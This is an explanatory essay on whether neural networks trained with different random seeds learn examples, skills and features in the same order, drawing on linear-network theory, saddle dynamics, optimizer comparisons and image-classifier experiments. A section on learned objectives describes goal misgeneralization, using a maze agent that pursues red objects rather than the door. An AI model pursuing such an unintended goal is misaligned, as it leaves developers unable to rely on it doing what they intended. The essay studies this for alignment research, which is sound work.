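# Do neural networks learn features in the same order every time they are trained? The evidence, and what it says about learned objectives

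## What it means to learn features in the same order

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start as random numbers, and training changes them a little at a time until the network does its task well. Because the starting weights are random, and the training data usually arrive in random order too, two networks of the same design trained on the same data end up with different weights. The networks still tend to learn things in much the same order, as Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall found in *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) for a range of image classifiers and one text classifier.

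How far this regularity extends matters for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If repeated training always led to the same internal features and the same goal, developers could learn a good deal about one system by studying another, but learning features in the same order is a much weaker regularity.

### A training run

Training needs a measure of error called the loss, a single number that is lower when the network's predictions are closer to the right answers. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, describe a network that uses particle detector data to tell electrons (labelled 0) from protons (labelled 1). With squared error as the loss, an output of 0.3 for a proton gives a loss of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and an output of 0.9 gives 0.01. The training loss is the average over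 all the training examples.

Gradient descent is the usual method for lowering it. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Each update moves every weight a small distance against its slope:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the size of each step. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset would be slow, so each step uses a small random batch of examples; the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends starting with a batch size between 32 and 256. The gradient for any one weight depends on the current values of all the others. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe this as a feedback loop, in which each update changes the gradient used for the next one. A chance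 event early in training could therefore have effects much later.

A training run is one complete training of a network, from random starting weights to its final state. A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some point during the run. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) assembled fifty runs of small language models, ten at each of five sizes. Each run takes 143,000 steps and leaves 154 checkpoints: one before training starts, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. Researchers infer the learning order from these checkpoints, so the spacing limits how precisely they can determine it. If two abilities both appear between step 50,000 and step 51,000, researchers cannot tell from the checkpoints which came first.

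### What a random seed changes

Computers generate "random" numbers by a fixed procedure, and the random seed is the number that starts it. In a training run, the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Image training often also alters the pictures at random, for example by flipping or cropping them. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) gives each of these three sources of randomness its own seed, and when all three seeds were fixed, repeated runs produced the same network.

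On large machines this is only nearly true, because processors working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The effect is small. In *The FID Lottery* (2026), 24 retrainings of an image generator with identical seeds varied in quality about a tenth as much as retrainings with new seeds.

"Data order" also means slightly different things in different experiments. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), every run trains on the same 200,000 examples five times, and the seed changes only their order. In the PolyPythias runs, the software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into sequences of fixed length, so a new seed produces sequences that appear in no other run, though the underlying text is the same.

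Random variation in either the starting weights or the data order can be enough to make training runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that varying either one alone for a language model produced nearly as much spread in the final loss as varying both.

Stein and Raidl illustrate how a small difference can grow with a formula from population biology, in which each new value is 4x(1 − x). After ten rounds, a starting value of 0.51 becomes about 0.53, while 0.52 becomes about 0.996. They do not think neural networks behave quite like this. In their view, the rule for drawing the starting weights matters more than the particular values drawn, and a new seed changes only the values. So we can't tell in advance from the mathematics of training whether networks trained from two seeds will learn features in the same order.

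### Order of examples, of skills and of features

"Learning order" can mean the order in which a network learns individual examples, measured skills or internal features. Evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the others.

The order in which a network learns examples is the easiest to measure. A researcher runs each checkpoint on a fixed set of inputs and records when the network first classifies each one correctly. Hacohen and colleagues did this for both training and test examples. This order shows which inputs are easy for a network, but not which features it uses to classify them. Two networks might both classify a picture of a cow correctly early in training, one from the animal's outline and the other from the grass behind it.

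A skill is an ability measured from outside, by accuracy on a task. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, built 91 small tasks, among them turning "run" into "running" and naming a country's capital. They date a skill to the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold, for instance 80%. They also tried dating it to the point where a model reaches a set fraction of its own best score. Under that definition the agreement between models dropped substantially, possibly because a weak model can reach most of its own low ceiling early without being able to do the task. Any claim about the order of skills is therefore a claim about an order under some threshold. (Their comparison is also between different models, which is a different matter from one model trained again with a new seed.)

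A feature is a property of the input that a network computes internally and uses, such as whether a word is a noun. Of the things a network learns, features are the hardest to assign a time to, because researchers can't observe them directly. A common instrument is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from the network's internal activity. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for parts of speech, named entities and five other properties of text at successive checkpoints. They penalised complicated probes, because an unrestricted probe can succeed even on an untrained network. A good probe score still shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

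### Same order, same features, same objective

The word "same" in this subject can attach to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

- Runs share an order: they acquire the same examples, skills or features in the same sequence.
- Runs end with the same features: the finished networks compute the same internal properties of their input.
- Runs end with the same objective: the finished networks pursue the same goal, including in situations unlike those of training.

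Two networks can reach the same milestones in the same order and still end up with different features, because they can reach those milestones through different internal mechanisms and can replace early mechanisms later in training. Even if their final features are identical, the networks can have different objectives, because their behavior can depend on different features among those they share.

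*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes networks that use two different algorithms for addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. One algorithm treats the numbers as angles and adds them, and the other uses the midpoint between two points on a circle. This shows that networks can learn the same skill through different mechanisms. But which algorithm a network learned varied with its design, so the result is little evidence of how often changing only the random seed would have this effect. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes that the algorithms really differ, arguing that both are versions of one more abstract procedure, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether two networks have "the same features" therefore depends partly on the level at which we describe them. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational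 Convergence*, found lasting internal differences between small image networks whose test scores agreed to within 0.2 percentage points, so matching accuracy does not guarantee the same features.

The learned objective is the goal that best explains what a trained system pursues, including in situations where training left that goal undetermined. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example. An agent learns to find its way through mazes and is rewarded for reaching the door, which is red in every training maze. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward during training. In a maze with a blue door and red objects that are not doors, the agent has to head for either the door or a red object. An agent with either goal may well detect both redness and doors.

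Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that a system's behaviour appears to serve from an objective that the system represents internally and uses to search among possible actions. By the first definition, even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but describing it that way isn't useful. Attributing a learned objective to a system is useful when it predicts what the system will do in new situations.

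*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) names the troublesome outcome in which an agent keeps its abilities in an unfamiliar setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea to any learning system and adds the condition that the system must still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. Without that condition, incompetence could be mistaken for a different objective.

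### Path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines path dependence as the sensitivity of the final model's behaviour to the details of the training process. The essay divides the idea into several properties, which it describes as probably correlated but able to vary separately. Two of these are easy to confuse. The result of training may depend on what the network learns early, and what the network learns early may differ from run to run.

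A shared learning order is evidence against differences between runs, but it doesn't show whether the final system depends on what the network learns early. The order may make no difference, so that training would produce the same system whichever features came first. Or the order may determine the result and happen to be the same each time, in which case a modest change to the data or the training procedure could reverse it and produce a different system. If the order never varies, repeating the run with new seeds cannot distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have to change the order deliberately.

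Order may matter because a feature learned early can remove the need for another that would have done the same job. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes the mechanism for networks that sort inputs into classes. Once one feature is enough to classify an example correctly, that example contributes little to the gradient, so it does little to drive the learning of other features. With the loss function most classifiers use, an example's contribution is proportional to the probability the network assigns to wrong answers. An example the network gets right with 99% confidence contributes one-fiftieth as much as it did at 50%. In the maze, an agent that learned to recognise red things first would already be finding every door, so the rest of its training would do little to teach it what a door looks like.

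A feature that is learned early can also be replaced later. The path-dependence essay sketches a case in which two training runs each seem to have settled on a different feature, until a more powerful component forms late in training and replaces both.

### Measuring agreement between two orders

Studies usually sum up the agreement between two learning orders with a rank correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Identical orders score 1, exactly reversed orders score −1, and unrelated orders score around 0. The most common version is Spearman's rho. With n items and no ties, it is

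rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Suppose run 1 learns five features in the order A, B, C, D, E and run 2 learns them in the order A, C, B, D, E.

| Feature | Rank in run 1 | Rank in run 2 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so rho = 1 − 6(2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9, which most readers would call strong agreement. The swap of B and C could still matter, for example if B is "this thing is red" and C is "this thing is a door". If learning either one first removes the need for the other, the two runs may end with different goals despite the high correlation. Swapping D and E instead would also give 0.9, whatever D and E were.

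Rho is even less sensitive to swaps in longer lists. With ten features, swapping two neighbours leaves rho at 0.988. With twenty it is 0.998, and with 91, the number of tasks Liu and colleagues used, it is 0.99998. Even if two competing features thirty places apart on a list of 91 swap places, rho only falls to about 0.986.

Ties also complicate the comparison. Liu and colleagues sampled roughly 20 checkpoints per model, so many of their 91 tasks have to share a rank, and they put every task that a model never learned into one group at the end. Tasks that neither model learned are therefore tied for last in both rankings, which can raise the correlation without giving any evidence about the order in which the models would have learned them.

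Rank correlation is still a reasonable measure of how similar two orders are overall. But to compare two particular competing features, it is more direct to report the share of runs in which one came before the other. Estimating that share precisely takes many runs. If B comes first in seven runs out of ten, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

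## Theory: why gradient descent might fix the order, and when chance decides it

Separate training runs learn features in the same order if the data, rather than the starting weights, determine how quickly each feature grows. The clearest case is a network simple enough to solve exactly. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) found a formula for the whole course of its training, which we can also use to work out when a new seed can change the order.

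### A network with an exact solution

Each layer of a linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, with no nonlinear step between layers. Two such layers can't compute anything that one couldn't, but they train differently because each input affects the output through the product of two weights.

Saxe and colleagues describe the training data by the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits these correlations into separate patterns, which are the linear network's version of features. Each pattern pairs one combination of inputs with one combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together across the dataset. In data about living things, a strong pattern might separate plants from animals and a weak one might separate robins from canaries.

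Suppose the network carries one pattern through a weight p on the way in and a weight q on the way out. The network's own strength for that pattern is a = pq, and the error is smallest when a = s. With a small learning rate, gradient descent on the squared error gives

dp/dt = q(s − a)/τ and dq/dt = p(s − a)/τ

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so neither can grow quickly while both are small. By the product rule, a changes at the rate (p² + q²)(s − a)/τ. Two weights that both start near zero stay roughly equal, which makes p² + q² about 2a, so

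da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ

The solution is an S-shaped curve. The strength a grows exponentially at first, but from such a low base that little seems to happen. Then it climbs steeply and levels off at s. It reaches half of s at

t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

where a₀ is the starting strength, which depends on the seed. The pattern's strength divides the whole expression, while the starting strength sits inside a logarithm. Doubling s therefore cuts the time nearly in half, but doubling a₀ only subtracts about 0.35τ/s.

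### Clear differences and near ties

Set τ = 1 and let the seed put a₀ anywhere between 0.0005 and 0.002, a fourfold range. The half-learning times are then:

| Strength s | Luckiest start (a₀ = 0.002) | Unluckiest start (a₀ = 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| 1.05 | 2.98 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 3.11 | 3.80 |

No seed in this range can make the network learn the pattern with s = 1 before the one with s = 3. But the ranges of learning times for the patterns with strengths 1.05 and 1 overlap. If the stronger pattern has the smallest starting strength and the weaker one has the largest, the network learns the weaker one first, at time 3.11 against 3.64. If the two starting strengths are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the weaker pattern comes first in about 31% of runs. A pattern needs to be about 26% stronger than another to come first every time.

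So the order is reproducible except among patterns of nearly equal strength, where it is random. How close in strength they must be depends on the size of the starting weights. Reducing all the starting strengths by the same factor delays the learning of every pattern, and delays weak patterns more, while the variation in learning time due to the seed stays the same. For a pattern with s = 1.05 to be learned before one with s = 1 in every run, the largest starting strength would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Many theorists study the limit in which the starting weights shrink to zero, where any difference in strength fixes the order. Their results therefore make the order look more reproducible than it would be with starting weights of ordinary size.

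### Random starts, noisy batches and depth

The exact solution assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the starting weights already line up with the patterns in the data. When the starting weights are random, the patterns share weights, and the full equations contain extra terms for the competition between them. Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with 100 simulations from random starts and found it still a good approximation, apart from some delay. They also saw similar curves in a network with tanh units, whose response flattens out for large inputs, but warned that this probably depends on the problem.

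Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, explain why a random start matters so little. When the starting weights are very small, the network first aligns its weights with the patterns in the data, while the loss barely changes. It then learns the strengths of those patterns, largest first. A pattern of strength s appears at about time ln(1/ρ)/(2s), where ρ is the scale of the starting weights. This has the same form as the half-learning time above. With a very large number of patterns, the separate steps merge into a continuous progression from strong to weak. Each pattern then has neighbours of almost equal strength, so I expect near ties to be common.

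The random order of the data has a similarly limited effect. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) added the noise that comes from training on small random batches. In their six-layer simulations, the network still learned five patterns from strongest to weakest, but more slowly.

Depth is a more serious complication. For a linear network with L layers of weights, Saxe and colleagues' equation becomes

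da/dt = L × a^(2 − 2/L) × (s − a)/τ

With L = 2 this is the earlier equation. With more layers, the starting strength is no longer inside a logarithm, so it affects the timing much more. For the same fourfold range of a₀, the equation implies that when L = 4 a pattern must be about twice as strong as its rival to be learned first in every run. As L grows without limit, the required ratio approaches four, so a pattern of strength 3 is no longer certain to be learned before one of strength 1. Corlouer and colleagues' simulations show that deep linear networks can still learn the strongest patterns first in practice, but this order tolerates less variation in starting strength than it does with two layers.

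### Stages in nonlinear networks

No comparable formula covers nonlinear networks in general, but several kinds also learn in stages. The explanation involves saddles, which are settings of the weights where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill, like the top of a mountain pass. The gradient is tiny near a saddle, so the loss stays flat for a long time before it drops.

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, show that a large network has saddles at which it computes the same function as a smaller network of the same design. When training starts from small weights, it can pass close to one such saddle after another, and the network gains one or a few working units each time. A unit may be a neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter slid across an image) or an attention head (a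 component that combines information from different positions in a text). This is a form of simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions before complex ones. Here, a simpler solution is one that uses fewer units.

Every run may therefore go from simple to complex, but not necessarily through the same simple solutions. Zhang and colleagues find that the data separate the stages in linear networks, as in the derivation above, while the starting weights separate them in networks whose units respond to the square of their weights, including a simplified form of attention.

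The second mechanism is a race in which the leader's relative advantage keeps growing. In the simplest case, each unit's weight v grows at the rate v². If two units start at 0.002 and 0.001, the first reaches 1 at t = 499, when the second has only reached about 0.002. Under exponential growth at a common rate, the first would still be twice as large as the second.

Attention heads are interchangeable, so it doesn't matter which head learns a feature first. But the starting weights can also affect the order in which features are learned. When Zhang and colleagues gave three patterns equal strength, the plateaus between stages disappeared in the linear network but only became shorter in the attention model. Because the patterns were equally strong, any order in which the attention model learned them must have come from the starting weights.

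Zhang and colleagues derive these dynamics only for two-layer networks and rely on simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones. Two-layer tanh networks are an exception because they begin in the same way but probably don't go on to visit a series of saddles. Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, although at intermediate sizes the networks still learn roughly from simple to complex. In the "lazy" regime, which very wide networks can enter, the internal features barely change during training, so there is hardly any order of feature learning for runs to share.

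In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), Bantzis, Simon and Jacot extend parts of the theory to deep networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. They prove that along the best route away from the first saddle, one direction dominates the weights of the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, it is at least twice as strong as any other.

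Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculated how long the first plateau lasts in networks with smooth units. If two layers start small, the plateau lengthens logarithmically as their starting scale shrinks. If three layers start small, halving their scale roughly doubles the plateau's length, and if four do, halving it roughly quadruples the length. The sensitivity to starting scale found in deep linear networks therefore carries over to nonlinear ones. They also found that when the network has a single output, several features leave the first plateau together, so there is no order among them. The data and the target fix the proportions of these features in advance.

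Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a different simplification, in which the layers train one after another from very small weights. Each layer amplifies the features that correlate best with the label and are simple to compute from the layer below. The data determine which features these are, and the random starting weights determine how each neuron mixes them. Two runs could therefore learn the same features in the same order even if none of their neurons matched. When data and training time were limited, the procedure matched or beat layer-by-layer gradient descent at classifying images as animals or vehicles, which is some evidence that it captures early learning.

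### Simple statistics before complex ones

Another way to define simplicity is by the statistics of the data. The average brightness of each pixel is a first-order statistic, the way two pixels vary together is second-order, and relations among three or more pixels are higher-order. *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that training begins with an essentially linear classifier, but did not establish why. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (2022) compared networks trained on a real dataset with networks trained on a series of artificial datasets that copied it with increasing precision. Early in training, the networks trained on the copies did about as well on real data as the networks trained on real data.

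Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on artificial ones. In one test, they adjusted the pixel values of images from one class to match the statistics of another. A dog adjusted to match the goldfish class still looks like a dog to a person. Between roughly step 16 and step 4,096 of training, the networks tended to assign such images to the class whose statistics they matched, most strongly around step 512. In another test, the artificial images had the right averages and pairwise relations for their class but were otherwise as random as possible. The networks became good at classifying these early in training and later got worse.

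Belrose and colleagues motivate the result by writing the average loss as a sum of terms, one for each statistic of the data. A term of order n carries a factor of 1/n!, which is 1/2 for second-order statistics, 1/6 for third-order and 1/24 for fourth-order. The higher-order terms should therefore contribute very little at the start of training. Belrose and colleagues present this as an intuition and do not prove that the terms become important in strict order.

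This argument doesn't depend on the particular starting weights, so it predicts the same broad progression for every seed. But the progression is very coarse. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, which form about 4.7 million pairs, and the argument doesn't predict which of the second-order features, those based on pairs, are learned first. Two runs could both go from simple to complex statistics and still start with quite different second-order features.

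Small starting weights seem to produce a similar progression in the vectors that represent words or symbols. According to *Context Staircase* (2026), these vectors first reflect how each symbol relates to the answer by itself, then how it relates to the answer in combination with one other symbol, and so on. Language models show a related progression in the word sequences they predict. This order doesn't always speed up learning. For example, when a network learns to add numbers on a clock face, a single number gives no information about the sum, so small starting weights can delay learning.

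### Skills as discrete units

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) apply a similar idea to skills. They propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete units, called quanta, and that networks learn the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, with a few skills needed constantly and very many only rarely, the average loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill suddenly. They confirmed this on toy datasets. For language models, they grouped predictions into skills automatically and tentatively found frequencies consistent with a power law. But the order of learning is an assumption of the model, so a good fit to the loss is only indirect evidence for it.

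*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) states the assumption that the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, just as the half-learning time of a linear pattern is roughly inversely proportional to its strength. It also compares the quanta model with the rival Domino model. The Domino model's predictions seem closer to published results on how loss falls with model size and training time, but neither model fits every case.

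If frequency works like strength in the linear network, the quanta model also predicts where runs should differ. Suppose the nth skill has a frequency proportional to 1/n. The first skill is then twice as frequent as the second, but the 100th is only 1% more frequent than the 101st. Using the 26% margin from the two-layer network as a rough guide, the 100th skill could change places with any skill down to about the 126th. The common skills would appear in nearly the same order in every run, while neighbours far down the list would often swap. The rank correlation between runs would still be close to 1. If the data give no clear ranking, the shared order should disappear, and researchers have built artificial datasets on which the shared order of examples does disappear.

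### Other training methods

The strongest-first rule depends on gradient descent giving strong patterns a larger push than weak ones. Muon, a newer method used by the developers of the language model DeepSeek-V4, among others, removes much of that difference. It splits each table of weight updates into patterns and makes them all the same size. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) shows that a simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns in a linear network at the same speed, so it finishes the weak ones first.

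With the same starting range as before, the simplified equations give times of 1.32 to 1.37 for the pattern with s = 1 to reach half its final strength, and 2.36 to 2.40 for the pattern with s = 3. (The time units differ from those in the earlier table.) The seed barely changes these times, and the order is always the same, but it is the reverse of the order under gradient descent. Measured by when they pass the same absolute level, the two patterns would be almost tied.

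These equations assume that each update uses the whole dataset. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, found that small random batches bring back the strongest-first order. When a pattern's gradient is small compared with the noise, Muon's updates point sometimes in the right direction and sometimes in the wrong one, and the average update becomes proportional to the true gradient again.

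Dragutinović and colleagues also trained image classifiers on handwritten digits to which they had added one bright pixel, whose position revealed the correct label. The networks could use either the digit's shape or the pixel. Those trained with ordinary gradient descent on small batches relied mainly on the shape, while those trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel, although the training images were identical. Making the pixel brighter could reverse which method did better on images without it. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) describes another exception, in which sharpness-aware minimization, a method that looks for solutions that tolerate small changes to the weights, amplifies minor features before major ones. So even if runs with one training method all learn features in the same order, runs with another method may learn them in a different order.

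### Features that compete for the same job

In the two-layer linear network, the order of learning doesn't affect the final result. The network learns every pattern to its full strength if it has enough hidden units and trains for long enough. If it has too few units, the only stable solution keeps the strongest patterns, regardless of which were learned first. Order matters only if training stops early, since the final model will lack whatever it hasn't yet learned, as Rawal and DeWeese point out.

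This happens because the patterns are independent, so learning one never removes the need for another. That assumption fails when either of two features could produce the right output. In the maze where every door is red, redness and "door" always occur together, so the singular value decomposition treats them as one pattern, and a linear network learns them as a blend. Suppose the redness signal has size 2 and the door signal has size 1 whenever the right output is 1. If both weights start very small, they grow in the ratio 2 to 1 and end at 0.4 and 0.2. A red object that isn't a door then produces an output of 0.8, and a blue door produces 0.2. Every seed gives nearly the same blend, and neither feature is learned first.

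A nonlinear network could learn the two features at different times, since recognising a door takes more computation than recognising a colour. The theory of Dandi and colleagues suggests that when two features predict the label equally well, the one that is easier to compute from the layer below has the advantage. The order would then be predictable when one feature is clearly easier. When the two are about equally easy, the order may depend on the seed. Gradient starvation could then make a small head start permanent by removing most of the gradient for learning the other feature. None of these theories gives the probability of that outcome. The exact solutions cover independent patterns, where a reversed order does no lasting harm, and the result on several features leaving a plateau together covers only the first escape.

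## Image classifiers trained many times

Most of the direct evidence for a shared learning order concerns the order in which networks learn examples, and most of it comes from image classifiers. Hacohen and colleagues found this shared order by training the same network design many times, up to 100 in some experiments, with a new random seed each time. They then compared which images the networks classified correctly at each stage of training.

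### Agreement and accessibility

An image's agreement score at a given epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training data) is the share of runs that classify it correctly at that point:

agreement = number of runs that classify the image correctly / number of runs

An image's accessibility score is the average of its agreement scores over training. Hacohen and colleagues sampled these scores at seven epochs. An image that every run gets right from the second of these epochs onwards scores 6/7, or 0.86, while one that every run gets right only at the last scores 1/7, or 0.14. A higher score means the networks learn the image earlier.

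Suppose 27 networks each classify 60% of the images correctly. If they had learned independently, about 16 of them would classify a typical image correctly, and around 95% of the images would have agreement scores between 0.4 and 0.8. A histogram of the scores would have one peak, near 0.6. If all 27 networks had learned the same images, 60% of the images would score 1 and the rest 0. The real histograms looked much more like the second case. They began with one peak at chance level and developed peaks near 0 and 1 within a few epochs. As accuracy improved, images moved from the lower peak to the upper one.

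Two peaks at one epoch show only that the runs get the same images right then. But images rarely leave the upper peak, so the runs keep adding roughly the same images at roughly the same stage, which implies a shared order. This is true of most runs taken together, though a single run can get an image wrong after getting it right. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counted how often this happened. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, only 31% of the images were never forgotten in any of the five runs. Seven epochs also give a fairly coarse order, since the agreement scores can't separate images that all the networks learn between the same two epochs.

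### How closely the orders match

The main experiment used ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and the network designs ResNet-50, AlexNet and DenseNet. Hacohen and colleagues correlated the accessibility scores from different groups of networks. They also made the comparison with AdaBoost, a method that isn't a neural network.

| Groups compared | Dataset | Correlation |
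|---|---|---|
| 13 ResNet-50s and 13 other ResNet-50s | ImageNet | 0.99 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 6 DenseNets | ImageNet | 0.97 |
| 27 ResNet-50s and 22 AlexNets | ImageNet | 0.87 |
| 100 small convolutional networks and AdaBoost, using pixels | CIFAR-10 | 0.35 |
| 100 small convolutional networks and AdaBoost, using features from a trained network | CIFAR-10 | 0.05 |

Although AlexNet gets 45% of the images wrong and ResNet-50 only 24%, the two groups got mostly the same images right when their accuracy was equal. The ResNet-50s then learned images that the AlexNets never learned. The small convolutional network and a linear version of it showed the same pattern. On five kinds of small mammal, the linear version reached 43% accuracy and the ordinary version 56%. The ordinary networks first learned the images that the linear ones could learn, and then learned others.

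Hacohen and colleagues found two-peaked histograms on every natural dataset they tried, including handwritten digits, faces and a set of programming questions that networks had to sort by language. Changing the learning rate, the training method or the batch size (from 1 to 2,500) made no qualitative difference. They also split a set of clothing pictures into 60 parts of 1,000 images and trained separate groups of networks on different parts. The groups still learned the same test images in almost the same order. So the order doesn't depend on the particular images a network trains on, as long as they are of the same kind.

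Part of this order reflects the order in which the networks learn the classes. On the small mammals, the only images that nearly all the networks got right early in training came from two of the five classes, and the other classes followed later. The networks seem to begin by using only a few of the labels, so two runs could learn many examples in a similar order just because they start using the labels in the same sequence.

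It is harder to say what makes an image easy. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues, 2021) compared learning order with simple image statistics, such as the number of segments and pixel variability. On the Pascal dataset of everyday objects, networks learned plainer images first. On a dataset of textures they learned busier images first, and they showed a weaker tendency to do the same on ImageNet. Hacohen and colleagues likewise found that the same image can be easy in one dataset and hard in another.

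The comparison with AdaBoost shows that the data alone don't determine the order either. AdaBoost adds simple classifiers one at a time, giving extra weight to the examples that earlier ones got wrong. The networks also learned most of the images that AdaBoost learned, but in a different order. Giving AdaBoost better features greatly raised its accuracy but lowered the correlation between the two orders to 0.05, so its weakness as a classifier doesn't explain the difference.

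### From group averages to single runs

The correlation of 0.99 compares the average of 13 networks with the average of 13 others. Averaging removes most of the chance variation between runs, so two single runs must agree less well than this. How much less depends on how the variation behaves. Suppose that an image's score in any one run is its true difficulty plus some noise, that the noise is independent from run to run, and that the runs are interchangeable. If two single runs correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n runs correlate at

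R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Solving for r gives

r = R / (n − (n − 1) × R)

With R = 0.99 and n = 13, r is 0.99/1.12, or about 0.88. Because 0.99 is rounded, r could be anywhere from about 0.83 to 0.94. Even single runs that correlated at only 0.5 would produce group averages that correlated at 0.93.

The formula works well on one real dataset. Toneva and colleagues counted how often each CIFAR-10 image was forgotten in each of ten training runs. The counts from pairs of single runs had an average correlation of 0.892. From that, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.976 between two groups of five runs, which matches the value they measured.

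For ImageNet, 0.88 may be somewhat too high, because Hacohen and colleagues describe training a separate set of networks for each of the seven epochs instead of following the same networks throughout. A network followed throughout that is slow to learn an image will probably get it wrong at several epochs in a row, and those errors don't cancel out as well as errors from separate networks do.

Daga and Ramu (2026) compared single runs directly in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*. They fine-tuned networks, so every run started from the same pretrained weights except for a random final layer. Over ten seeds, they recorded the epoch at which each network first classified each image correctly. On retinal scans, the average rank correlation between two runs was 0.41 for one network design and 0.72 for another. On photographs of birds, it was 0.52 and 0.56. These correlations are much lower than 0.88,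 perhaps because a pretrained network learns most images within a few epochs, which leaves little order to measure. By the formula, averages of 13 such runs would still correlate at roughly 0.90 to 0.97.

An earlier version of Daga and Ramu's analysis found almost no agreement between runs, with correlations between 0.002 and 0.137. It matched images by their position in the training list, but each seed had produced a different list, so it compared unrelated images. The error produced no warning, and the low correlations looked like a real negative result.

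Even a Spearman's rho of 0.99 allows a typical displacement of about 4% of the dataset, which is 2,000 places in a list of 50,000 images. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, found shifts of about this size when they trained 40 networks on CIFAR-10 and ranked the images by several measures of difficulty. Between two rankings, each based on an average of five runs, the median image moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset, depending on the measure, and 5% to 20% of images switched between the easier and harder halves. A shared order of examples is therefore reliable for broad groups of images, but much less so for any particular pair.

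The differences between network designs are larger than chance alone would produce. Averaging over 27 ResNet-50s and 22 AlexNets should leave very little chance variation, so most of the gap between 0.87 and 1 probably comes from the designs themselves. Kwok and colleagues could tell two designs apart using the difficulty scores of just eight well-chosen images. Daga and Ramu found a similar effect when they looked at which images networks forget. Rank correlations were 0.37 to 0.59 between runs of one design and only 0.19 to 0.30 between designs.

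### Datasets without a shared order

Hacohen and colleagues built two artificial datasets on which the two peaks disappeared. The first contained striped patches in 12 classes, one for each combination of three colours and four orientations. The orientations were 45 degrees apart, but the stripes in each patch could be tilted up to 30 degrees from their class's orientation, so neighbouring classes overlapped. The agreement scores formed a single peak that widened as it moved slowly towards 1, though two peaks partly returned on the test images at the end of training.

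The second dataset had two classes of random points, with 3,072 numbers per point. The numbers averaged 0 in one class and 0.1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Any single number is almost useless for telling the classes apart, but an ideal classifier using all of them would be right about 99.7% of the time. On this dataset, the agreement scores looked just like those of networks that had learned independently. One would expect this if the examples were nearly tied in difficulty, so that chance decided which ones were learned first.

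The result for shuffled labels is less settled. Hacohen and colleagues gave each of the 2,500 small-mammal training images a random label. The networks memorised every label but did no better than chance on test images. The researchers measured how two-peaked the agreement scores were with an index that is 0 when every score takes one of two values and 2 for a bell curve. The index never exceeded 0.22 during training with the true labels, but was always at least 1.07 on the training images with random labels, which suggests that each network memorised the images in its own order.

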